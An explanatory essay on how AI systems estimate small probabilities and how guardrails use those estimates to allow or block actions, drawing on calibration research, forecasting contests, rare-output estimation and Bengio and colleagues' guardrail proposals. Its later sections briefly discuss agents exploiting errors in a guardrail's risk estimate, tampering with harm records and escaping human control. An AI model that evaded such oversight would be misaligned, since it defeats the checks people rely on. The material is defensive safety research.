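Some models don't write their confidence in words. A decision model receives a question with a list of options and directly returns a probability for each. Antunes and colleagues describe a simple way to train one by reinforcement learning. The model picks option a with its stated probability p_a and earns

r_a = c_a − p_a

where c_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right choice that the model thought unlikely earns a lot, and a right choice that it was sure of earns almost nothing. They credit Anthony Maio, who developed an open decision model, with noticing that this reward trains the model on the Brier score. The proof has three steps, in which ∇ stands for the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases a quantity fastest:

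1. The standard training method, REINFORCE, changes the model by r_a × ∇ ln p_a each time it picks option a.
2. Since the model picks option a with probability p_a, the average change is Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ ln p_a, where the sum covers all the options.
3. Because p_a × ∇ ln p_a equals ∇p_a, the average change is Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a, which is −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)².

The last sum is the Brier score for several options, so training reduces it on average, at half the rate of direct training on that score. On a yes/no question, the sum counts the same error twice, once for each option. The factor of one half cancels this double counting, so the average change is exactly the same as in direct training on the ordinary Brier score, (q − y)².

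The proof treats the reward as a fixed number when it calculates each change. If a program instead adjusted p_a to maximize the average reward, the best report for a yes/no question with a true risk of p would be p/2 + 1/4. A system that assessed hospital updates with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would learn to report about 25%.

Using the Brier score as the REINFORCE reward also failed in the single run reported in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026). On SST-5, which asks for a rating of film reviews on a five-point scale, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 11.1%, well below the 20% expected from random guessing. On another test set, which contained no rating questions, accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 94.8%, so that test set alone would not have revealed the problem. One plausible explanation is the loophole described above, since a wrong option with a low stated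 probability has a small Brier penalty. Using correctness minus the stated probability as the reward avoided the collapse, with an accuracy of 62.3% on SST-5.

### When direct scoring is better

Reinforcement learning estimates how to adjust the model from a sample of its choices, which adds noise. If developers know the right answer to each training question, they can instead calculate the penalty on the model's stated probabilities and reduce it directly. Antunes and colleagues prefer this direct method because it has the same optimum without the sampling noise. They use the sum of the logarithmic and Brier penalties. The logarithmic penalty is heavy for confident mistakes, while the Brier penalty is bounded and is meant to limit the influence of a few wrong labels.

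They recommend reinforcement learning when developers can see only the result of the option the model chose. For example, if a model sends a legal document to the wrong department, developers do not learn from the mistake which department was right. Reinforcement learning is also the natural choice when a model writes out its reasoning before it states a probability, as in RLCR, because the probability then depends on words the model picked at random.

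The evidence on how much the choice matters is mixed:

- Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, trained the same decision model both ways, three times each. Direct training had an average accuracy of 72.0% and a calibration error of 0.093, against 71.7% and 0.076 for reinforcement learning. The difference in calibration is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Their direct method also used the logarithmic penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling.
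- *StartLux-Decision* (2026) found a clearer advantage for direct training. A direct objective based on the logarithmic score reduced the calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points, compared with ordinary training on the same data. Reinforcement learning from sampled answers did not improve calibration.

Training a model directly with a proper scoring rule does not ensure calibration on new cases. On multiple-choice questions held back from training, Antunes and colleagues' model had an average confidence of 86.5% but an accuracy of 67.8%. Rescaling its log-odds afterwards reduced the calibration error from 0.188 to 0.033. The same kind of adjustment slightly increased the calibration error on yes/no questions, from 0.012 to 0.030.

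For the hospital updates, direct scoring is possible whenever staff record what happened. The question has only two answers, so learning that "no harm" was right also shows that "harm" was wrong. Direct scoring also lets developers choose the logarithmic penalty, which matters a great deal for small risks. Suppose a network reports a risk of q = 1 in 1,000 for updates whose true risk is p = 1 in 10,000. Training adjusts the network's logit, and under the logarithmic penalty the average push towards the right value is q − p, or 0.0009. Under the Brier penalty, it is 2q(1 − q)(q − p), which is about 500 times weaker. For a report of 30%, it would be only 2.4 times weaker. Increasing the Brier reward enough to correct small probabilities would therefore make the push at moderate ones far too strong. Rewarding correctness minus the stated probability has the same weakness, because on average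 it follows the Brier score.

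## How well AI systems estimate probabilities near zero and one

A scoring rule can reward accurate reports of small risks, but checking a system's accuracy takes far more cases for small risks than for moderate ones. As noted earlier, if the true risk of harm is 1 in 10,000 per update, there is still a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 30,000 hospital updates.

### What a record without harm can show

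The figure for 30,000 updates follows the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent cases, a statistician can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about ln 20, or 3.0.

A record of 30,000 harmless updates supports the claim that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. It can't confirm a reported risk of 1 in 10,000, because a risk of 1 in a million would produce the same record 97% of the time. To measure the risk with a standard error of 10%, a hospital would need to observe about 100 harms, which would take about a million updates if the risk is 1 in 10,000.

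A decision often needs a single estimate rather than an upper limit, and when the event has not yet occurred, that estimate depends heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a contrast agent, which patients receive before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the risk of the old agent, while the observed frequency is zero.

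The table shows the estimated risk for the next patient under four priors. Each prior works like a small imaginary record in which *a* out of *a* + *b* patients had a reaction, so the estimate after 167 real patients without a reaction is *a*/(*a* + *b* + 167).

| Prior | a | b | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 1 | 1 | 0.59% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30% |
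| Limiting case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawn from experience with the old agent | 0.042 | 27.96 | 0.022% |

Statisticians use the first three priors to represent little or no information, but here they give quite different answers, one of which is exactly zero. Winkler and colleagues prefer the fourth, which starts from the old agent's average risk and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times as high.

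They also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate, because overstating one small probability can make a more important one too low. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 healthy newborns without a false alarm when one author's daughter tested positive for a disorder that affects 1 baby in 250,000. If the false-alarm rate is at the limit given by the rule of three, the chance that she had the disorder is about 2%. With their own estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it is about 5%.

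### Why ten bins hide small risks

Researchers usually calculate the expected calibration error with ten equal bins, which puts every report from zero to 10% in the same bin. Suppose 100 of a million hospital updates cause harm. A system that always reports zero has a calibration error of 0.0001, one that always reports 1 in 1,000 has an error of 0.0009, and one that always reports 1 in 100 has an error of 0.0099. Rounded to two decimal places, these are 0.00, 0.00 and 0.01. RLCR's error of 0.03 on HotpotQA was a good result for those questions, but on the hospital updates a system could overstate every risk a hundredfold and still have a lower error.

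Errors inside a bin can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster uses the same two probabilities as forecaster B in the earlier example, 1 in 100 and 1 in 99,100, but gives the higher one to 9,000 updates that all turn out to be harmless. The expected number of harms is still 100, and 100 still occur, so the binned calibration error is zero even though the warnings were worthless.

Bins that each cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, would expose both problems, but the lowest bins would each need tens of thousands of cases.

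### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting contests are the best public record of how AI systems assign probabilities to real events. In 2024, Karger and colleagues found that language models did worse on ForecastBench than superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 on the benchmark in October 2025, and GPT-4.5 had 0.101.

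That gap has since closed, or nearly so. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Tests of whether these systems were less accurate than superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison also depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already claimed parity for a single system, on tests that included 498 ForecastBench questions.

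ForecastBench draws some of its questions from prediction platforms and generates the rest from data such as share prices. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions, which often concern one-off events. On the generated questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary leaderboard, which lists a system once at least 225 of its questions have resolved.

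Metaculus compares bots with people who answer the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. A team of the best bots scored −1.25 against the professionals (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal performance. The team scored −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions in this comparison. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03 against the professionals. The human comparison has stayed small, and Wilson and Bash of Metaculus used 100 questions for it in early 2025.

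In September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only about four months. A cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

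These contests are good evidence that AI systems can forecast politics, business and technology about as well as skilled people, but almost no evidence of how well they estimate risks of 1 in 10,000. Even if a bot had reported a probability near zero for all 297 questions in the spring tournament and none of the events had happened, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1% on how often such events happen, or 6% if there were only fifty questions.

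### Results at the ends of the scale

A few studies break down their results by stated probability. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models seemed fairly well calibrated for events they gave less than a 10% chance, but overconfident about events they considered likely. Qwen-32B was nearly certain of events that happened only half the time. GPT-4.1's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies up to about 70%, above which its accuracy dropped sharply.

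*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it reported a probability below 10% or above 90%. A weaker model had similar calibration in the middle of the scale but did much worse at the ends. Both results suggest that the main danger is overconfidence rather than hedging towards 50%, and the second suggests that stronger models are less overconfident. However, a model can be almost always right at the extremes and still be poorly calibrated. If it reports 5% for 1,000 events and only two of them happen, it has overstated the risk 25-fold.

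The evidence on overconfidence is mixed. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, and most did worse than a forecaster who always reports the base rate. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, all the selected models were better calibrated than the market, which had a calibration error of 0.069. A model can have a lower calibration error than the market and still be overconfident, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

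Neither study of probabilities near zero and one establishes whether models round very small credences to zero. A bin from zero to 10% groups reports of 0% with reports of 9%, and a few reports near 9% can account for most of the bin's expected events.

If models are more overconfident when they report high probabilities than low ones, the wording of the hospital's question could affect how safe an update looks. Asking "Will this update be safe?", which calls for an answer near 100%, could make the update look safer than asking "Will this update cause harm?", which calls for an answer near zero. The hospital could ask both questions and check whether the answers add up to 100%.

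Surprises also tend to come in groups. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. For example, a forecast from the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. An event with a probability of 5% should happen one time in twenty, so one surprise is only weak evidence that the forecasts are poor. But twenty forecasts about AI progress may all fail for the same reason, which would make them closer to one test than twenty. The rule of three assumes independent cases, so its limit of 3/n would be much less reliable for 30,000 updates that share the same software.

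### Ways of asking for a small probability

The format of an answer can prevent a system from reporting a small risk accurately, however good its estimate. Metaculus asks its own bots to finish with a probability in the form "ZZ%", from 0 to 100. A model that answers in whole percentages must choose between 0% and 1% for a risk of 1 in 10,000. Metaculus also reminds the bots in the prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, so some of their low reports may reflect the instructions.

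Other formats are coarser or much finer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asked models to place their confidence in one of ten classes. The lowest class, labeled "No chance", covers 0 to 10%. The forecasting prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks for a decimal between 0 and 1, so a model can answer 0.0001.

| Format | Smallest value above zero | Answer for a credence of 1 in 10,000 |
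|---|---|---|
| Ten verbal classes | none | "No chance" |
| Whole percentage | 1% | 0% or 1% |
| Share of "yes" among 100 sampled answers | 1% | almost always 0% |
| Percentage with two decimals | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Whole number of harms per million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| Decimal or "1 in N" | no fixed limit | 0.0001 or 1 in 10,000 |

Instead of asking for a number, developers can also ask the model a yes/no question and read the probability that its output layer gives to the word "yes". This probability can be extremely small, but a tiny value may show only how strongly training has favoured the word "no". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites earlier work in which stated confidence often diverged from these token probabilities, as it did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

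Sampling many yes/no answers has a similar weakness, in addition to its coarse scale, because it measures how consistently the model answers. A model that considers an update very probably harmless may answer "no" every time, whether it puts the probability of harm at 1% or 1 in a million. Averaging several stated probabilities makes more sense, since Smolin and Wilder found that separate runs of a model can give quite different numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) instead asks for five estimates in one response and lets the model repeat the same number, to avoid artificial variation.

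It may also help to ask models for a probability for every candidate answer, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In experiments cited in *Hearsay or Fact?*, this improved Brier scores and calibration on several sets of questions, especially for smaller models, but made both worse for one small model on difficult mathematics problems.

People's probability estimates can change enormously with the format of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it gave participants examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

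The survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which caused the drop. Nobody can score these answers against outcomes either, so the lower numbers are not necessarily better. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods for eliciting low probabilities among the institute's research aims. The "1 in X" format can express small risks, but there is no evidence yet that it makes estimates of them more accurate.

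There is somewhat better evidence on how people read small probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that expected frequencies may be more useful than percentages for risks below 1%. It also warns against comparing risks in the form "1 in X", because some readers take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. A fixed denominator avoids that mistake. For example, the hospital could ask how many of a million similar updates would cause harm, and answers of 100 and 10 would be easy to compare. Whether this wording also improves a model's estimates would need to be tested.

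### Estimating rare outputs by calculation

If the rare harm is something a language model itself might do, developers don't have to rely on a stated probability. They can estimate the probability by running the model many times, and statistical methods can reduce the number of runs needed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on three very small models. They picked single words or word fragments that a model would output with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion when given random text of a particular type. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type, then estimated them with each method using only 65,536 runs.

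Some methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose one in a million inputs triggers the output. If a tester makes each of those inputs 500,000 times as likely to be drawn, half of the sampled inputs will trigger the output. Counting each of those as 1/500,000 of an event gives an average of one in a million, which is the true rate.

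The other group of methods extrapolates from the model's internal activity. The main method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activity recorded in each run into two parts, then pairs each first part with the second parts from all the runs. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

Squared error has the same weakness here as the Brier score, so Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

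p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It gives a decision threshold c a weight of 1/c², compared with 1/c for MacKay's earthquake rule and a constant weight for the Brier score. Both groups of methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often produced. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They change the weight to 1/(c + ε)^α, where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the loss finite at zero. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about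 the same loss as one ten times too high. When α is above 1.5, the low estimate gets a larger loss.

Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest outputs because none of the inputs it sampled triggered them. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, just as six successive steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance, have a combined chance of one in a million. With α at 1.5, this method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With α at 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better because underestimates were penalized more heavily and it tended to overestimate. The best method therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse.

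These experiments involve tiny models and single words. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also samples complete texts, using a distribution tilted towards the rare event.

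### Forecasting what a small test would miss

Jones and colleagues forecast how a model will behave over many more queries than its developers have tested. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method concentrates on those:

1. Measure the probability p for every query in a small test and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p).
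2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
3. Extend the line to find the highest score to expect among a larger number of queries, and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Extending a straight line through those points gives the worst of 10,000 queries a 1 in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce nothing dangerous.

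Each test of the method used 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
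| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average factor of more than 3,000. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The lower rate is useful because underestimates give developers false confidence.

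Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. This takes a single run of the model, but it misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17, but the task was easier because the probabilities were much larger.

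Jones and colleagues did not forecast beyond about a thousand times the size of the test, and they assumed that later queries would resemble the earlier ones. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption. The hospital could use the method to estimate how often its agent will propose a destructive command, because it can run the agent on thousands of sample tasks. To estimate how often a reasonable-looking update damages records, it would also need a test copy of its servers that fails in the same ways as the real ones.

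## Using an AI's harm estimate to allow or block an action

A forecast of how often an agent will propose destructive commands helps a hospital prepare, but a guardrail has to decide about each command as it arrives. It should block an action when the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. The hospital's threshold of 1/(1 + L), where L is the loss from a harm, assumes that a harmless action is worth 1 unit. If it is worth B units and the probability of harm is p, the guardrail should block the action when

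p > B / (B + L)

The more severe the harm, the closer the threshold is to zero.

### Thresholds for severe harms

With the hospital's stricter threshold of 1 in 100,000, the guardrail should block the update, which has an expected loss of about 10 units and an expected benefit of about 1. If the system reports 1 in 1,000,000 instead, the expected loss appears to be 0.1 units, and the guardrail allows the update. An error of less than 0.0001 in the reported probability therefore reverses the decision.

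Regulators set limits in the same range. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), UK nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. A hundredfold error could therefore move a plant from one limit to the other. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) gives the same two figures as the ends of the US Environmental Protection Agency's acceptable range for an individual's risk of death. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

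The limit would be lower still for a catastrophe that could kill everyone. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from UK radiation policy, which, on his reading, does not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. He argues that a consistent policy would require the annual risk of a global catastrophe to be far below 10^−15.

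Some guardrails set the threshold from past cases instead. *CORA* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a phone. The guardrail gives each proposed action a risk score between zero and one and runs the action only if the score is at or below a threshold. Developers calibrate the threshold to limit how often an action is both harmful and executed. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, as long as it tends to be higher for harmful actions. But the standard version of this method, conformal risk control, needs at least 9,999 past cases to guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, even if no executed action in those cases caused harm.

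### A pessimistic bound on an unknown risk

Nobody knows the true probability of harm, and several explanations of the data may imply different values. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, low estimates from the others can outweigh the one that correctly predicts harm. Taking the highest estimate avoids that, but it lets a single member with an implausible theory block every action.

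Their method takes the highest estimate among the plausible theories only:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability, with the most probable first.
2. Add up the posterior probabilities of each theory and all those ranked above it. Keep the theory if its own probability is at least a fraction f of that total.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives, and block the action if it is above the limit.

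The table shows an invented example with three theories about a hospital update.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Share of the total in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update is routine | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% |
| It contains an ordinary bug | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% |
| Someone has tampered with it | 1% | 1 in 20 | 1% |

If f is 0.5%, all three theories remain, the estimate is 1 in 20, and a guardrail with a limit of 1 in 1,000 blocks the update. If f is 5%, the tampering theory is excluded and the estimate falls to 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average over all three theories is about 1 in 2,000, so when f is 5%, the method meant to be pessimistic is less cautious than averaging.

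If f is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true risk for any action at any time. The proof starts from the fact that when the data come from the true theory, one divided by that theory's posterior does not rise on average. A standard inequality then implies that the chance of the posterior ever falling below δ times the prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it stays above f. Since the total in step 2 is never more than one, the true theory then always remains on the list, so the highest estimate on the list is never lower than the true theory's own.

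The proof does not require independent data, but it assumes that the theories can be listed, that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero, and that the system can calculate the posterior exactly. The second assumption is Cromwell's rule applied to theories. Any positive prior is enough for the theorem, but a tiny one makes the guardrail extremely cautious. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, f must be below 1 in 20,480. If the true theory had a prior of one in a trillion, f would have to be below 1 in 20 trillion, and a very implausible theory that predicts disaster could block almost any action.

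δ is also a problem for very small risks. A 5% chance that the bound fails at some point is 5,000 times the hospital's stricter threshold of 1 in 100,000. A failed bound does not necessarily lead to harm, but the theorem does not limit the risk when the bound fails. Reducing δ to 1 in 100,000 would require f to be about 5,000 times smaller.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data from a fixed source. It uses the theory for which the posterior multiplied by the probability of harm is highest. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so any other theory with a higher product must give harm a higher probability than the true theory does. But the result does not specify how much data is enough.

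### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game in which an agent chose one of ten options each turn, for up to 25 turns. Each option had ten visible features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features raised the average reward. The agent began with all 1,024 possible lists equally likely and updated its beliefs after each reward. If a reward went above a set level, the game exploded and ended, so the options with the best average rewards were also the most dangerous. The researchers designed the game this way to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

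Each guardrail was tested in 10,000 games. One used the pessimistic bound, another the simpler bound, and a third the average over all theories. A fourth used the true probability of harm, which would not be available in practice. A game ended if the guardrail rejected every option.

The averaging guardrail prevented all explosions at low limits but allowed many at higher ones. The guardrail using the pessimistic bound rejected almost every action when f was close to zero, which kept both explosions and rewards low. It rejected few actions when f was close to one, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of f, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The simpler bound was also very cautious, although it assumes independent data and the game's data were not independent.

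For larger values of f, the pessimistic estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when f was large, so the good overall rate came from the less dangerous actions. An average success rate can therefore hide failures on dangerous actions, where a guardrail matters most.

The game was a favourable test of the method because the true theory was always on a short list and the computer could calculate every posterior. A neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to prevent an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. They also discuss the possibility that the system that records harm fails. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make the same predictions until the first failure, after which the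 data favour the second. If f is small enough, both will probably stay on the list until then. If the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with them.

### Comparing release with silence

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that decides whether to release each of the predictor's answers. It calculates

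increase = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

The guardrail withholds an answer if it would raise the harm estimate by at least α, a limit that the designers choose. A decrease counts as zero. The guardrail can check an agent's proposed actions in the same way by comparing each one with a cautious default.

The paper gives no value for α. The next table uses α = 1 as an illustration, so the guardrail allows the odds of harm to rise by a factor of up to about 2.7. The last column applies the expected-loss rule to the same cases. With a benefit of 1 unit and a loss of 999 units, that rule blocks any action that raises the probability of harm by more than about 1 in 1,000.

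| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Increase in log-odds | Log-odds rule, α = 1 | Expected-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.54 | allows | blocks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.69 | allows | allows |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.30 | blocks | allows |

The two rules disagree in the first and last rows. The log-odds rule allows the first, which would add 100,000 harms over a million cases, and blocks the last, which would add nine. No single value of α would make the rules agree, because matching the expected-loss rule would take an α of about 0.006 when the risk without release is 20% and about 6.9 when it is one in a million.

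### The case for a relative threshold

An absolute threshold limits the risk itself, while a relative threshold limits how much an action changes it. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of dying whatever a medical system says. An absolute limit of 1 in 1,000 would block every answer, even though none of them changes the risk. A relative threshold counts only the risk an answer adds. This is a reason to subtract the background risk, which the expected-loss rule in the table also does, but not to measure the increase in log-odds.

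A better argument for log-odds is that some errors cancel out. Suppose the true risks are 1 in 1,000,000 without release and 1 in 100,000 with it, but the predictor overstates both a hundredfold, giving 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The increase in log-odds is still about 2.3, but the increase in probability is a hundred times too large. This is an advantage because predictors may be much better at ranking two actions by risk than at estimating the exact risk of either. The advantage disappears if the predictor understates only the risk of release.

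A log-odds rule also doesn't require designers to put a value on the harm. The paper's examples include an AI system escaping human control or gaining excessive power. If the background risk of such an event is very low and the damage would be enormous but hard to quantify, a tenfold increase in risk is a good reason to stop and look more closely. The rule is too permissive for harms that are already common. A guardrail could apply both tests and block an action that fails either one. This would block the actions in the first and last rows of the table, but it would also cause more false alarms.

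Any comparison also depends on what happens when the guardrail blocks an action. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is safe, and say that cases where withholding one is risky need a separate analysis. The hospital may face such a case, because refusing a security update leaves its servers open to attack. If the guardrail's estimate covers only the damage that faulty software could do to records, it could block an update that would reduce the hospital's total risk.

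### What clipping hides

The 2026 proposal clips probabilities at ε and 1 − ε to keep the log-odds finite, but it does not specify a value for ε. Suppose ε is 1 in 1 million, and releasing an answer would raise the risk from 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million. Without clipping, this hundredfold increase in risk would raise the log-odds by 4.6, well above an α of 1. With clipping, both probabilities become 1 in 1 million, so the measured increase is zero and the guardrail releases the answer.

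Clipping effectively adds an absolute threshold to a relative rule. With these values, if the background risk is below ε, the guardrail blocks an answer only when releasing it would bring the risk to at least about 2.7 in a million. Without clipping, if the background risk were zero, the guardrail would block any answer that carried a positive risk, because any rise from zero is an infinite relative increase.

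Whether it is acceptable to ignore risks below ε depends on the size of the possible loss. For a hospital update that could lose 99,999 units, an added risk of one in ten million adds about 0.01 units to the expected loss, so ignoring it is reasonable. For a catastrophe that would kill 6.5 billion people, the figure Ord and colleagues used for the Large Hadron Collider, the same added risk means 650 more expected deaths. Designers should therefore choose ε as carefully as they choose α.

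### Epistemic caution

The guardrail also needs accurate estimates. Bengio and colleagues define epistemic caution by comparing the predictor's reported probability with the ideal Bayesian posterior. For a chosen level ρ, the predictor fails on a question if it reports a probability within ρ/2 of zero or one while the posterior is more than ρ away from that same value. The predictor is epistemically cautious if the share of questions it fails in actual use approaches zero as training continues.

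The choice of ρ determines which errors count as failures. Suppose the posterior for harm is 1 in 10,000 and the predictor reports 1 in 1,000,000. This is a failure if ρ is 1 in 20,000, but not if ρ is 1%, because the posterior is then also below ρ. The paper's result covers every level of ρ, but the proof requires the predictor's error to fall below ρ/2, or 1 in 40,000 for the smaller ρ.

The proof also assumes that training brings the predictor's answers close to the posterior on nearly all questions, which is the most difficult part. Even then, Bengio and colleagues note that the predictor may be overconfident on rare questions. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail wrongly rates as safe could make those questions much more common. The posterior itself may also be wrong if the data contain too little information about a danger.

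One recommendation is to leave a margin for error when a decision depends on a threshold. For example, if the predictor's error may be as large as 1 in 1,000, a reported probability of zero doesn't establish that the posterior is below 1 in 100,000. A margin helps only if the error is smaller than the threshold, which for severe harms requires extremely accurate predictions.

### A conditional safety theorem

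The paper's main safety result concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose errors work together to cause harm. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit called A_safe. The theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

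The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the dispute is over whether R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In the paper's example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. According to the paper, the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a predictor that misunderstands one common form of manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason.

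The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

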